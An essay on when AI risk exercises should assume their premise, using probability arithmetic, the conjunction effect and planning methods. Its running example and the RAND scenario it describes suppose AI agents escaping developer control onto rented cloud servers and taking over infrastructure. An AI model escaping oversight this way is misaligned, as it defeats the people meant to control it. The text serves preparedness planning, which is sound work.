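# Setting Plausibility Aside in AI Risk Scenario Exercises: When It Helps and When It Distorts

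## What it means to assume that an event happens

Exercises about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often begin by telling participants to assume that a certain event, the premise, has happened, and not to argue about whether it could. Participants who do this set plausibility aside, meaning that they reason from the premise without first judging how likely it is. Organisers want this because a group that spends the whole session debating whether a crisis could occur never discusses what anyone would do in it. The main worry about the practice comes from psychology experiments, which have found that people who imagine an event often come to think it more likely.

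Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe an exercise of this kind, which they ran four times from spring 2025 at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Each time, 11 to 14 people, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior national security advisers. They heard that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that the government could not work out who was behind it. When they met again, a week later in the story, a briefer confirmed that AI agents, programs that do tasks on their own, had carried out the attack. Nobody controlled these agents, which had spread through networks around the world and begun to take over factories. The facilitator, playing the national security adviser, asked what the president should do.

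The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume that technology and world politics have otherwise stayed much as they are. An official who finds the scenario far-fetched can take part as fully as one who expects it to happen next year.

### The formats and their usual rule

People work from a premise in four main formats:

- A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to an unfolding fictional crisis.
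- A war game is an exercise in which opposing players make decisions that change what happens next.
- In a model test, researchers put an AI model into an invented situation and record what it does.
- A conditional forecast is an estimate of how probable one event is if another event happens.

In practice, people don't distinguish sharply between tabletop exercises and war games. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) says that no single definition of war gaming is generally accepted, and uses one in which the players' decisions affect the sequence of events and the events affect their decisions. By that definition, the RAND exercise is a tabletop exercise, even though its designers sometimes call it a game, because they wrote the story in advance and nobody plays the AI agents.

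The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *Situation Manual* (2020), a fill-in template for American emergency planners, contains the usual rule about the premise. Players are to assume that "the exercise scenario is plausible and events occur as they are presented." This rule combines two assumptions. Players can assume without harm that events occur as presented, because that concerns only the story. But whether the scenario is plausible is a question about the real world, and a player who still assumes that it is after the exercise ends believes it without evidence.

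### Where the practice comes from

The UK Ministry of Defence traces modern war gaming to Prussia in the 1820s. Political crisis games developed at RAND in the 1950s, when two divisions built rival political-military war games, one quantitative and one qualitative, as *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, argued that planners had to think through a nuclear war step by step, however repellent or remote it seemed. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that nobody, however thorough, can list the things that would never occur to them, and that games help people discover them. He defended crisis games in a 1964 exchange of drafts with two RAND colleagues. One of those colleagues, Robert Levine, thought the arguments were still relevant enough to republish in 1991, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

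RAND's AI exercises draw on a later method, which Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) used in *"The Day After..." Study* to examine the spread of nuclear weapons. More than 200 people took part in four series of exercises, each built on a scenario in which someone uses a nuclear weapon. Teams of 6 to 12 first advised the president on "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear situation, then on "the day after" nuclear use. Finally, they went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and considered how to make such a scenario less likely. The researchers considered a two-sided game but rejected it, partly because separate games might differ too much to compare. A fixed premise gave every team the same problem. Millot and colleagues did not claim that their findings were statistically relevant, only that they had uncovered the main schools of thought in Washington.

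### Supposing, believing and judging how likely

A supposition is a claim that someone treats as true for the sake of reasoning, without believing it. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) describes supposing as provisional belief revision, in which a person temporarily accepts the claim and adjusts her other opinions to fit. Because the revision is provisional, the opinions that participants adjust during an exercise should lapse when they stop supposing the claim.

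People can suppose things they could not sensibly believe. Nobody can sensibly believe "It's raining but I don't believe it's raining", yet anyone can suppose it, because it can rain without their noticing. Supposing therefore cannot simply be a temporary form of believing. *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition* uses sentences of this type to raise a problem for the standard view, on which a person who supposes something reasons as she would if she believed it. An exercise about slow detection can therefore use the premise "An AI agent has escaped and none of us believes it has".

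War gamers have their own terms for the same attitude. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) borrow the term "magic circle" for the special place and time that a game creates, where players accept the limits that the rules impose. They treat this as much the same thing as the willing suspension of disbelief. Players can accept those limits and still know the odds. Perla had observed that players who know roughly how likely the outcomes are will more readily attribute an unlikely result to chance, when they might otherwise suspect the control team of contriving it. His remark concerns results during play, but it gives some reason to doubt that telling players frankly how likely the premise is would spoil an exercise.

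Discussing likelihood is harder than necessary because people use four words interchangeably that have different meanings. An event is possible if nothing rules it out. It is plausible if it fits well with what people already know, a definition quoted in *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020). It is probable if its chance of happening is high. It is imaginable, in the sense used here, if people can easily picture it.

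An hour-long outage at a data centre next year could have several causes. A meteorite through the roof is possible and easy to picture, but it is extremely unlikely and doesn't resemble the usual ways data centres fail. The failure of both backup generators during a power cut is plausible, because engineers know exactly how it would happen, but it is improbable at a well-run site. A mistake in a configuration file is far more probable than either, though hardly anyone outside the industry would think of it.

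Montgomery and Nelson describe how frightening scenarios lead people to treat what is possible as if it were probable. The extreme case is the "one percent doctrine", under which a threat with a 1 percent chance of being real is treated as a certainty. They call the American fixation on Iraq's weapons programmes a tragic example. They also cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who pointed out that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, a highly unlikely way for a war to start.

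Montgomery and Nelson see a place for what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, which focuses on an event's impact and sets aside its probability, when probabilities are very low or unknown. But they object to doing it carelessly.

### "If it has happened" and "if it were to happen"

There are two ways to suppose something, and they can lead to different answers. Philosophers usually show this with a pair of sentences from Ernest Adams, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* reproduces. The first is "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." The second says that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. Anyone who knows that Kennedy was murdered will accept the first, but accepting the second requires believing in something like a second gunman standing by.

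A person who supposes that an event *has* happened (the indicative kind) revises her opinions as she would on learning of it, including her opinions about what led up to it. If she instead supposes that the event *were* to happen (the subjunctive kind), she holds its past fixed and imagines the event happening anyway, as if a small miracle had brought it about.

Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026) give a numerical example in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*. Alice, who works in an office, puts the probability of a fire at 0.5 percent. The alarm goes off in 98 percent of fires and has a 15 percent chance of going off when there is no fire. If Alice supposes that the alarm has gone off, her probability for a fire rises to 3.2 percent. If she supposes that it were to go off, for instance through a malfunction, her probability for a fire stays at 0.5 percent. Her probability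 that staff will leave the building is 98 percent in both cases, because in this model the evacuation depends only on the alarm.

An AI premise usually brings other assumptions with it. If an AI agent has escaped from its developer, then the developer's safeguards failed, its monitoring may have missed the escape, and the model may be more capable than its makers thought. All of this makes the agent harder to stop. Players who imagine the agent appearing in today's networks without those earlier failures face an easier problem. RAND's instruction to keep technology and politics much as they are today encourages players to imagine it this way, although the story itself reads like news of a confirmed attack.

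In *Politically Unthinkable*, Michaels makes the related complaint that writers of nuclear scenarios work out what commanders could do once someone uses nuclear weapons, but avoid asking what political purpose the use would serve. A premise that doesn't explain how the event came about is quicker to write and easier to play, but it leaves out facts that could change the response.

### A running example

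A small calculation shows how a premise affects judgement. The probabilities in it are illustrative, not forecasts.

- S is "an AI agent copies itself onto rented computers outside its developer's control within three years".
- F is "authorities cannot shut it down within 48 hours".

P(S) is the probability of S, and P(F | S) is the conditional probability of F given that S is true. Eva and colleagues quote Thomas Bayes, who linked conditional probability to supposition as early as 1763, when he wrote of the probability of a second event "on the supposition the first happens". In modern notation, P(F | S) is P(F and S) divided by P(S). This definition gives no P(F | S) for a player who thinks S is impossible, because P(S) must be above zero, but even one chance in a million is enough.

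The overall probability of F has two parts, one for the case where S happens and one for the case where it does not:

P(F) = P(F | S)P(S) + P(F | not S)P(not S)

The second part is zero here because if no agent escapes, the authorities have nothing to shut down. If P(S) is 0.02 and P(F | S) is 0.7, then P(F) = 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014, or 1.4 percent.

In a tabletop exercise that assumes S, the players may discover that no agency has clear authority to make a cloud company cut off a customer in the middle of the night, or that the large cloud companies can do it within the hour. Either discovery is useful because it bears on P(F | S). If the second leads the players to lower P(F | S) from 0.7 to 0.4, P(F) falls to 0.008.

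The premise has no bearing on P(S), because the designers could have written an escape into the story whether the real chance was 2 percent or 1 in 10 million. But suppose that after two hours of playing through the consequences, an escape feels more likely to the players, and their P(S) drifts from 0.02 to 0.08. With P(F | S) still at 0.7, their probability of the failure, P(F), rises from 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 to 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.056, a fourfold increase with no new evidence.

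Both changes can happen at once, and the drift may then hide what the players learned. If P(F | S) falls to 0.4 and P(S) rises to 0.08, P(F) is 0.032, more than double the players' starting figure, even though everything they learned was reassuring.

Gebharter and colleagues describe a general rule, Jeffrey conditionalization, for recalculating the total probability when the probability of S changes and the conditional probabilities stay fixed. The rule suits a change in P(S) that comes from evidence. But the arithmetic is the same when P(S) changes only because an exercise made S vivid, so a person can't detect the error from the calculation.

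Some changes in P(S) are justified. If a player who works for a cloud company mentions that customers can rent servers without proving who they are, the others have learned something about how easily an agent could do the same, and they should revise P(S) accordingly. The remark would justify the same revision if they heard it outside the exercise. Afterwards, though, players may not be able to tell how much of the change came from the remark and how much came from the story.

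The formula also requires supposing S in the indicative sense, so P(F | S) is the probability of F on learning that S has happened. A player who instead imagines an agent with no history, loose in today's networks, may well give a lower number, which should not be used in the formula. The same mistake can occur at each step of a longer chain of conditional probabilities, running from an escape to a failed shutdown to serious harm.

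Anyone who designs, runs or reads an AI exercise therefore needs to find out whether assuming S teaches people enough about P(F | S) to be worth the time, and whether those people finish with a higher P(S) than their evidence supports.

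## Deciding whether to set plausibility aside

People commission AI exercises to test whether a response would work, to choose which risks deserve money first, or to find out how likely an event is. They can set aside P(S), the probability that the scenario's premise comes true, only when testing a response.

In the running example, an agency wants to know whether it could shut down an escaped AI agent within 48 hours. The answer depends on P(F | S), the probability of failure given an escape. If nobody has the legal power to cut off a cloud customer at night, the agency has that problem whether P(S), the probability of an escape, is 2 percent or 0.002 percent. Its staff can therefore assume the escape for the exercise without losing anything.

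A finance ministry choosing between risks also needs to know how likely each one is. Suppose it has 5 million to spend, either on a measure that would save 400 million if an AI agent escaped or on barriers that would save 100 million in a severe flood. If the probability of escape, P(S), is 2 percent and the probability of the flood is 10 percent, the expected savings are 8 million from the AI measure and 10 million from the barriers, so the barriers are the better choice. If P(S) is 8 percent, the AI measure's expected savings rise to 32 million and it becomes the better choice. Officials who merely assumed each event in turn would see only the savings of 400 million and 100 million, and would probably fund the AI measure without asking how likely either event was.

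An exercise that assumes a scenario gives no evidence about how likely that scenario is, so someone who wants a probability should ask forecasters. In *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles for the think tank fp21, Thomas Scherer found robust evidence for trained human forecasters and for statistical prediction. He found little evidence that foresight methods, such as working through scenarios, are effective. Scherer calls this gap "a yellow light, not a red one", because people in the field have shown little interest in evaluating their methods.

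### Risks that likelihood filters leave out

The main argument for setting plausibility aside is that people who screen risks by likelihood tend to screen out the new ones. The British government has used such a filter in its National Security Risk Assessment, a classified assessment of the emergencies and threats facing the country. According to an internal guide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials included a risk only if there was a credible possibility of its occurring within two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For attacks, they could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability, and that the country was vulnerable.

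A 2 percent chance over three years is several hundred times higher than the floor, so the escape in the running example would easily qualify if officials accepted the figure. Getting them to accept any figure would be harder, because the guide also let them leave out a risk when there was too little evidence to assess it. An event that has never happened can be left out for this reason, however likely it is. The alternative test for attacks may not help either, since an agent that escapes by itself has no human attacker whose intentions officials could study. Numbers this small are also easy to get wrong. The guide converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001 percent, which is a hundred times too low.

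The government has since relaxed part of the rule. For the 2023 public version of the register, officials considered malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, as ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reported. They still discard extreme or implausible versions of a hazard before scoring it, according to the UK government's *Health security risk assessment* (2025).

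Planning around a narrow set of scenarios can leave a country unprepared. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry said that "The UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". The Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes the two infectious disease scenarios in the 2019 assessment. Officials assumed that pandemic influenza could kill 820,000 people and that any other emerging infection would kill about 200. They based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, although their expert advisers had said that a new infection was likely and that they could estimate nothing more about its likelihood or impact. Nobody planned for a coronavirus pandemic, which the Inquiry judged foreseeable after SARS and MERS.

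The Inquiry concluded that planners should give less weight to likelihood and prepare for unlikely events too. But a coronavirus pandemic would very probably have met a minimum likelihood threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year. Planners left it out mainly because they treated influenza as representative of all pandemics. An exercise that began "assume that a coronavirus has reached pandemic scale" could have drawn attention to the lack of preparation for mass testing, tracing and isolation without requiring players to agree on the odds.

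Judgements about what AI can plausibly do also go out of date quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and frontier AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in a run that ARC Prize verified, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. If an organiser had rejected a premise in March because it required a model to do well on such a test, that judgement would have been out of date by the end of November. Changes like this are a reason to update probabilities rather than do without them.

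### Planning for many futures at once

When experts cannot agree on probabilities, a condition known as deep uncertainty, planners look for options that would help in many futures. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to governments in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They object to "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials rank risks by likelihood and impact and then prepare for those at the top. They think working out what a response would require is easier than ranking the risks. In one of their examples, which is very close to the running example, a model copies itself onto rented cloud computers before its developer has released it. Anyone who imagines this happening today can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers that agency would need.

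The researchers first built a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class, they chose three features that a scenario either has or lacks. For cyber threats, these were whether someone intends the outcome, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three features give eight combinations, and the team looked for scenarios to fit each one. They sampled for variety and ignored likelihood. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the more severe. The library has 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures).

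They then listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do, each of them an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For every scenario, a rater asks three yes-or-no questions about a capability:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable:** could a generally competent government use it in time without having prepared specifically?
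- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically replace it?

The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales, giving reasons before scores. The rater makes all of these judgements assuming the scenario happens, so even someone who finds it absurd can answer.

Officials choose how to turn the ratings into priorities. Under a "no-regret" rule, they count the scenarios in which a capability applies, helps at least partly and does no severe harm. Under a stricter rule, they count only those in which the capability would change the course of the crisis. They can also look at only the existential scenarios.

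So far the team has tried this on 13 of the 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice. They judged that all but one of the 13 would generally need advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The strict rule was the exception. Mobilising institutions met it in only 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing deployed AI systems.

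If those rankings hold up in a full study, which is far from certain, governments could start on coordination before agreeing how likely any of the scenarios is. The research team did the ratings itself, and Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the specific ranking tentative. A full study would take thousands of expert judgements, many of them guesses about things no state has ever done. A different team would also have built a different library. Governments can use the method to identify what they should be able to do, but not to decide when to invest or how to divide a budget.

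The method still depends partly on probability. Suppose one capability helps in 20 scenarios and another in 5. Without weights, the first ranks higher, even if the 5 scenarios are far more likely than the 20. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of scenarios in the library then acts as a hidden weighting, and that explicit weights would bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid. Their ranking is therefore a good way to find capabilities that many responses would share, but it doesn't reliably show how much each one is worth.

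### Working backwards from the event

In "What If?" analysis, intelligence analysts set plausibility aside by assuming that a future event has occurred, then work backwards to explain how it came about. Huber, writing for the US Army War College's *War Room*, applies this technique to the use of carfentanil, an extremely potent opioid, as a weapon of mass destruction. He thinks it helps by directing analysts' attention to the indicators that would precede the event, when they might otherwise dwell on its consequences.

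An analyst who assumes that an AI agent has escaped might conclude that it first needed a way to pay for computers, an account in someone's name and a gap in the developer's monitoring. The exercise gives the analyst these three things to check, but any evidence about P(S) comes from the results of the checks.

Banks use a similar method called a reverse stress test. They start from a loss and look for a crisis that would cause it, whereas in an ordinary stress test they calculate their losses from a crisis the supervisor specifies. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) covered 110 banks. Each had to invent a geopolitical crisis that would reduce its core capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points and explain how it would respond. Supervisors asked for the scenario most relevant to the bank, which did not have to be the most likely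 one. The banks' scenarios had triggers including wars, sanctions, supply disruptions and cyberattacks.

The responses were much less varied. 59 percent of banks planned to suspend dividends or cut other distributions, and 40 percent planned to sell portfolios or assets. Such plans look reasonable for one bank, but they may work less well if many banks try them at once. The supervisors could spot this weakness without knowing the probability of any of the 110 scenarios. An AI exercise could reveal the same problem if several agencies planned to call the same few engineers.

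Supervisors let banks ignore likelihood while inventing scenarios, but likelihood still had some part in the test. The ECB picked a target loss broadly in line with past banking crises. It also used likelihood to check the results, warning that a bank needing a statistically implausible shock to reach the target might have a low risk profile or might be using models that were not sensitive enough.

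### What people lose by ignoring the odds

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that when emotions are strong, people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little attention to its likelihood. He describes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a risk. To avoid losing $20, the median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. To avoid a short, painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The probability rose 99-fold in both cases, but the amount people would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half.

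Sunstein's own experiment is weaker evidence. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, raising the risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 increased the average answer from $71 to $194. When he described it in gruesome detail, the same change raised the average from $133 to $241. The percentage increase was less than half as large with the gruesome description, as he had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

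Players can neglect probability even if an exercise does not raise their estimate of P(S). A player might leave still believing that an escape has a 2 percent chance, yet support whatever spending would prevent it. Asking players for P(S) would not detect this, so an organiser would have to ask what they would spend at two different probabilities. Organisers also cannot rely on reassurance. Sunstein cites studies in which people became more concerned about a low-probability risk after discussing it, even when they heard mostly trustworthy assurances that harm was very unlikely.

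But Sunstein also gives two reasons to focus on the worst case. He allows that people who cannot assign probabilities at all might do well to concentrate on it, following the maximin principle, which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He also observes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people ignore real dangers, and that attention to the worst case can get them to take precautions. An exercise may therefore do most good for officials who have been treating a small risk as zero, but it could make things worse for those who are already frightened.

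A sharp objection to scenarios without probabilities comes from finance. In *A coherent framework for stress testing*, Berkowitz complained that risk managers never explicitly assigned probabilities to their stress scenarios, so they had no guidance on how much the results mattered. Rebonato (2015) takes up this complaint in *How to Escape the Statistical Purgatory of Stress Testing*, arguing that a stress test is useful only if it passes the "Should we worry?" test. In his account of *A Financially Justifiable and Practical Implementable Approach to Coherent Stress Testing*, he says that anyone using a stress test to decide how much capital a bank needs must have at least an order-of-magnitude estimate of the scenario's probability.

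Without such an estimate, people tend to make one up. Rebonato (2024), in *Investor climate scenarios need to be probability-aware*, describes how investors did this with climate scenarios that came without probabilities. Some assumed that all the scenarios were equally likely. Others took the two extremes as the limits of what could plausibly happen, or assumed that a scenario called "Middle of the Road" must be the most probable. The scenarios' creators, who had policymakers and regulators in mind, had made none of these claims.

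Rebonato would estimate P(S) using judgement, especially about causes, so he can reply to defenders of bracketing who say that nobody has the data to do this for an unprecedented AI event. He points out that the break-up of the euro was very plausible in the summer of 2012, although nothing like it was in the historical records. He also says that most people would struggle to state their chance of being hit by a car tomorrow, but could safely guess a 40 to 60 percent chance of ending up in hospital if it happened. This example also supports the defenders, because it suggests that P(F | S) is often easier to judge than P(S), which is a good reason to work on it separately. However, P(S) still has to be estimated, because it can't be worked out from P(F | S) alone.

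*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining the two kinds of work by having people create plausible futures and also judge how probable each one is. Players can then reason freely from a premise, and readers of the results don't have to guess how likely the premise is.

Assuming that an event will happen can also lead planners to overlook ways of preventing it. British influenza planners worked from a scenario that largely left out efforts to slow the disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that they treated the resulting illness and deaths as inevitable and gave no thought to stopping the spread. Organisers can guard against this by adding a prevention stage, as in the RAND nuclear exercises, where players were taken back to "the day before".

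Finally, no government can prepare for everything. Katharine Hammond, who ran the British secretariat responsible for emergency planning from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the secretariat did not realistically have the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues would reply that governments can prepare capabilities that many scenarios share. Hammond described the British system in a similar way, saying that officials used risk assessment to identify capabilities they could adapt rapidly in an emergency. That system still failed to prepare the country for Covid-19, because officials derived those capabilities from scenarios that didn't include the right kind of disease. General-purpose preparation saves money, but somebody still has to choose which premises to prepare for, and likelihood is one of the few grounds for choosing.

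### How precisely someone needs to know P(S)

Some decisions need only a rough P(S). Suppose that failing to shut down an escaped agent within 48 hours would cost 2 billion, and that a certain measure would cut P(F | S) from 0.7 to 0.5. If an agent escapes, the measure saves (0.7 − 0.5) × 2 billion = 400 million on average. If none escapes, it saves nothing. The expected saving is therefore P(S) × 400 million, and the measure pays for itself when

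P(S) > cost of the measure ÷ 400 million

The table applies this rule to three possible prices for the measure, using both the players' estimate of 2 percent before the exercise and the 8 percent they drifted to.

| Price | Pays when P(S) exceeds | At P(S) = 2% (expected saving 8 million) | At P(S) = 8% (expected saving 32 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 million | 0.05% | Buy | Buy |
| 5 million | 1.25% | Buy | Buy |
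| 20 million | 5% | Don't buy | Buy |

The drift changes the decision only when the price is between 8 million and 32 million, so here it affects only the decision at 20 million. At 0.2 million, a sceptic who puts P(S) at 0.1 percent and an alarmed colleague who puts it at 20 percent should both buy, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. At 20 million they need a careful estimate of P(S), and they should not get it from people who have just spent two hours imagining an escape.

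What players learn about the response can also change the decision. If the exercise shows that the measure would cut P(F | S) only to 0.6, the measure saves 200 million and every threshold doubles. If it costs 5 million, it is now worth buying only when P(S) is above 2.5 percent. For an agency that puts P(S) at 2 percent, buying it would be a mistake, which the exercise corrects without changing that estimate.

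A measure that also helps in other emergencies is worth funding at a lower P(S). Suppose the 20 million measure saves the full 400 million after an escape and has an expected saving of 16 million in other crises. The expected saving from an escape then has to cover only the remaining 4 million, which it does when P(S) exceeds 1 percent. This is the financial argument for the shared capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues favour, although the 16 million itself depends on an estimate of how probable the other crises are.

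The rule tests one measure at a time, so a measure that passes isn't necessarily the one to fund first. At a price of 5 million and a P(S) of 2 percent, the AI measure pays for itself, but the flood barriers save more for the same money.

Very large losses make the threshold tiny. If the measure costs 20 million and would save 400 billion given an escape, it is worth buying whenever P(S) exceeds 0.005 percent, or 1 in 20,000. Hardly anyone can tell by judgement whether a new kind of event is more or less likely than that. The same arithmetic would justify spending 20 million on each of the many other catastrophes that people can describe and can't confidently rule out. A government that can't afford all of these measures has to compare the probabilities of the catastrophes, however rough the estimates.

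## Writing the premise and choosing how much detail it carries

The premise of an exercise is usually a few sentences long. The designer chooses which event to assume, whether to assume its cause as well, what else about the world stays fixed, and how many details to add. The last choice is the hardest, because details make an event easier to respond to but often make it seem more likely, even though they make it less likely to happen.

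### The event and its cause

The premise should begin when the response has to begin. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or a tangible harm, because these make it easier to tell when a crisis has started and where someone could intervene. "An AI agent has copied itself onto rented computers outside its developer's control" gives players a clear starting point. If the premise is "AI has become dangerous", players will spend the session deciding what has happened.

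The premise should also leave open the question the exercise is meant to answer. If the premise says that nobody can shut the AI agent down, an agency can't use the exercise to find out whether it could.

The designer does not have to expect the event. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2000) recounts how New York City tested its agencies' response in 1999 to widespread computer failures caused by the date change to 2000. Officials were confident that the failures would not happen, but they used the test to gather useful data.

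Whether to specify a cause is less obvious. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) uses the example of a kitchen with no oatmeal. If nobody went shopping, there is probably no bread either, but if the children ate the oatmeal, there is still bread for breakfast. The cause of an agent's escape matters in the same way. If the agent rented computers through an account that staff had given it, the developer can close the account. If it exploited a flaw in the cloud provider's systems, there may be no account to close, and the provider can't trust its own controls.

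Virmajoki doesn't find this worry very serious, because a person can imagine the oatmeal gone and keep everything else the same. Lebow disagrees, arguing that "surgical" changes to history are no more realistic than surgical air strikes. The right choice for an exercise depends on its purpose. Players can check whether any agency has the legal power to cut off a cloud customer without knowing how the agent escaped. If they will be asked for P(F | S), the probability that a shutdown fails after an escape, they also need to know how it escaped. The facilitator can keep this secret at first, as in the RAND exercise, but should know the answer.

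### Changing as little as possible

In 1996, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments, which are claims about what would have happened if a past event had gone differently. Virmajoki sets out all six. You can also use them to check a premise about the future. The two premises below are versions of the running example.

The well-made version reads: "This morning, an American AI developer discovered that one of its agents had copied itself onto computers outside the developer's control. The agent rented them from large American cloud companies, paying through an account that staff had given it for a test. Everything else is as it is today."

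The badly made version reads: "It is 2029. After a trade war, governments have abolished their AI safety agencies. AI has become far more capable than anyone expected. A rogue AI has taken over the world's data centres and nobody can switch it off. Everything else is as it is today."

| Criterion | Well-made version | Badly made version |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity: specify the assumed event and the outcome in question | One escape, with the result of the shutdown left open | Several events, with the result already decided |
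| Logical consistency: the assumptions fit together | An agent with a payment account can rent computers | AI has leapt ahead, but defenders still have today's tools |
| Historical consistency: alter as few known facts as possible | One developer's agent has escaped | Governments, trade and technology have all changed |
| Theoretical consistency: respect well-established theory | The agent has the money and computers it needs to run | The AI runs everywhere, whatever hardware it finds |
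| Statistical consistency: respect well-established frequencies | One company's safeguards have failed | Every data centre's defences have failed together |
| Projectability: imply something that people can test | Investigators can check whether developers give agents such accounts | It gives investigators nothing definite to check |

The most useful of these for a designer is historical consistency, also known as the minimal-rewrite rule. Players take part because they know how today's agencies, laws and companies work, and each change to the world makes some of that knowledge useless. Lebow attributes a similar argument to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that the more you alter people's goals and circumstances, the harder it is to predict their behaviour. Lebow adds that the kind of change matters more than the number. Several small, realistic changes can make a better premise than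 one enormous one.

A change made to explain the premise can also undermine it. Lebow imagines that Richard Nixon won the 1960 presidential election and, being more hawkish than Kennedy, bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But a hawkish Nixon might well have sent American forces into the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. The badly made premise has the same fault, because it abolishes the AI safety agencies to explain why the AI got loose and so leaves any player who came to represent one of them without a role.

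Its line about technology fails because, if AI has become far more capable, the people hunting the rogue system probably have better AI too. A designer who wants them to have only today's tools has to explain why. The philosopher Jon Elster raised a similar objection to the economic historian Robert Fogel, who had argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because someone would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. Elster replied that a society able to build cars early would also have built railways.

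The criteria about theory and statistics are harder to apply. Lebow objects that international relations has no generally accepted theories to test a counterfactual against, and nobody has a record of how often AI agents escape. An organiser who applied these two criteria strictly could reject almost any new kind of event, so it is safer to use them to check for contradictions.

A far-fetched premise can still be useful. Lebow defends "miracle counterfactuals", which change history in ways that could not plausibly have happened, as a way to examine a theory's assumptions. A designer could use an impossible premise to find out what players take for granted, but should not ask them for P(F | S) afterwards.

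### How added detail makes an event seem more likely

Adding a detail to a premise cannot make it more probable. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), because B happens whenever A and B both happen. But people often judge the detailed combination more likely than one of its parts, which is called the conjunction effect.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that added detail can make a statement seem more probable, using a description of a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. One gave her job as bank teller, and another combined that job with activity in the feminist movement. Of the undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89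 percent ranked the combination as more probable than the job alone. So did 85 percent of doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses on the subject.

The researchers then asked 142 students which of just those two statements was more probable, and 85 percent still chose the combination. But when the researchers described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. Feminism fitted the original description so well that adding it made an unlikely job seem more likely.

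Premises are more like the forecasts in the same paper. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the probability of events in the following year. Half of the students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2 percent. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1 percent.

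Professionals made the same error. That July, the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Its average estimate was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would also completely suspend relations. Its average was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high.

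Each participant in the flood and Poland experiments saw only one version, so nobody contradicted their own estimate. Exercise players are in the same position as the groups that read the detailed versions, because they never see the bare event next to the full story.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. A break in relations would be quite likely if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and that raises people's estimate that both will happen. In the running example, readers can easily see how an agent with a payment account could rent computers. This makes the whole story more convincing, even to readers who don't know how often developers give agents such accounts.

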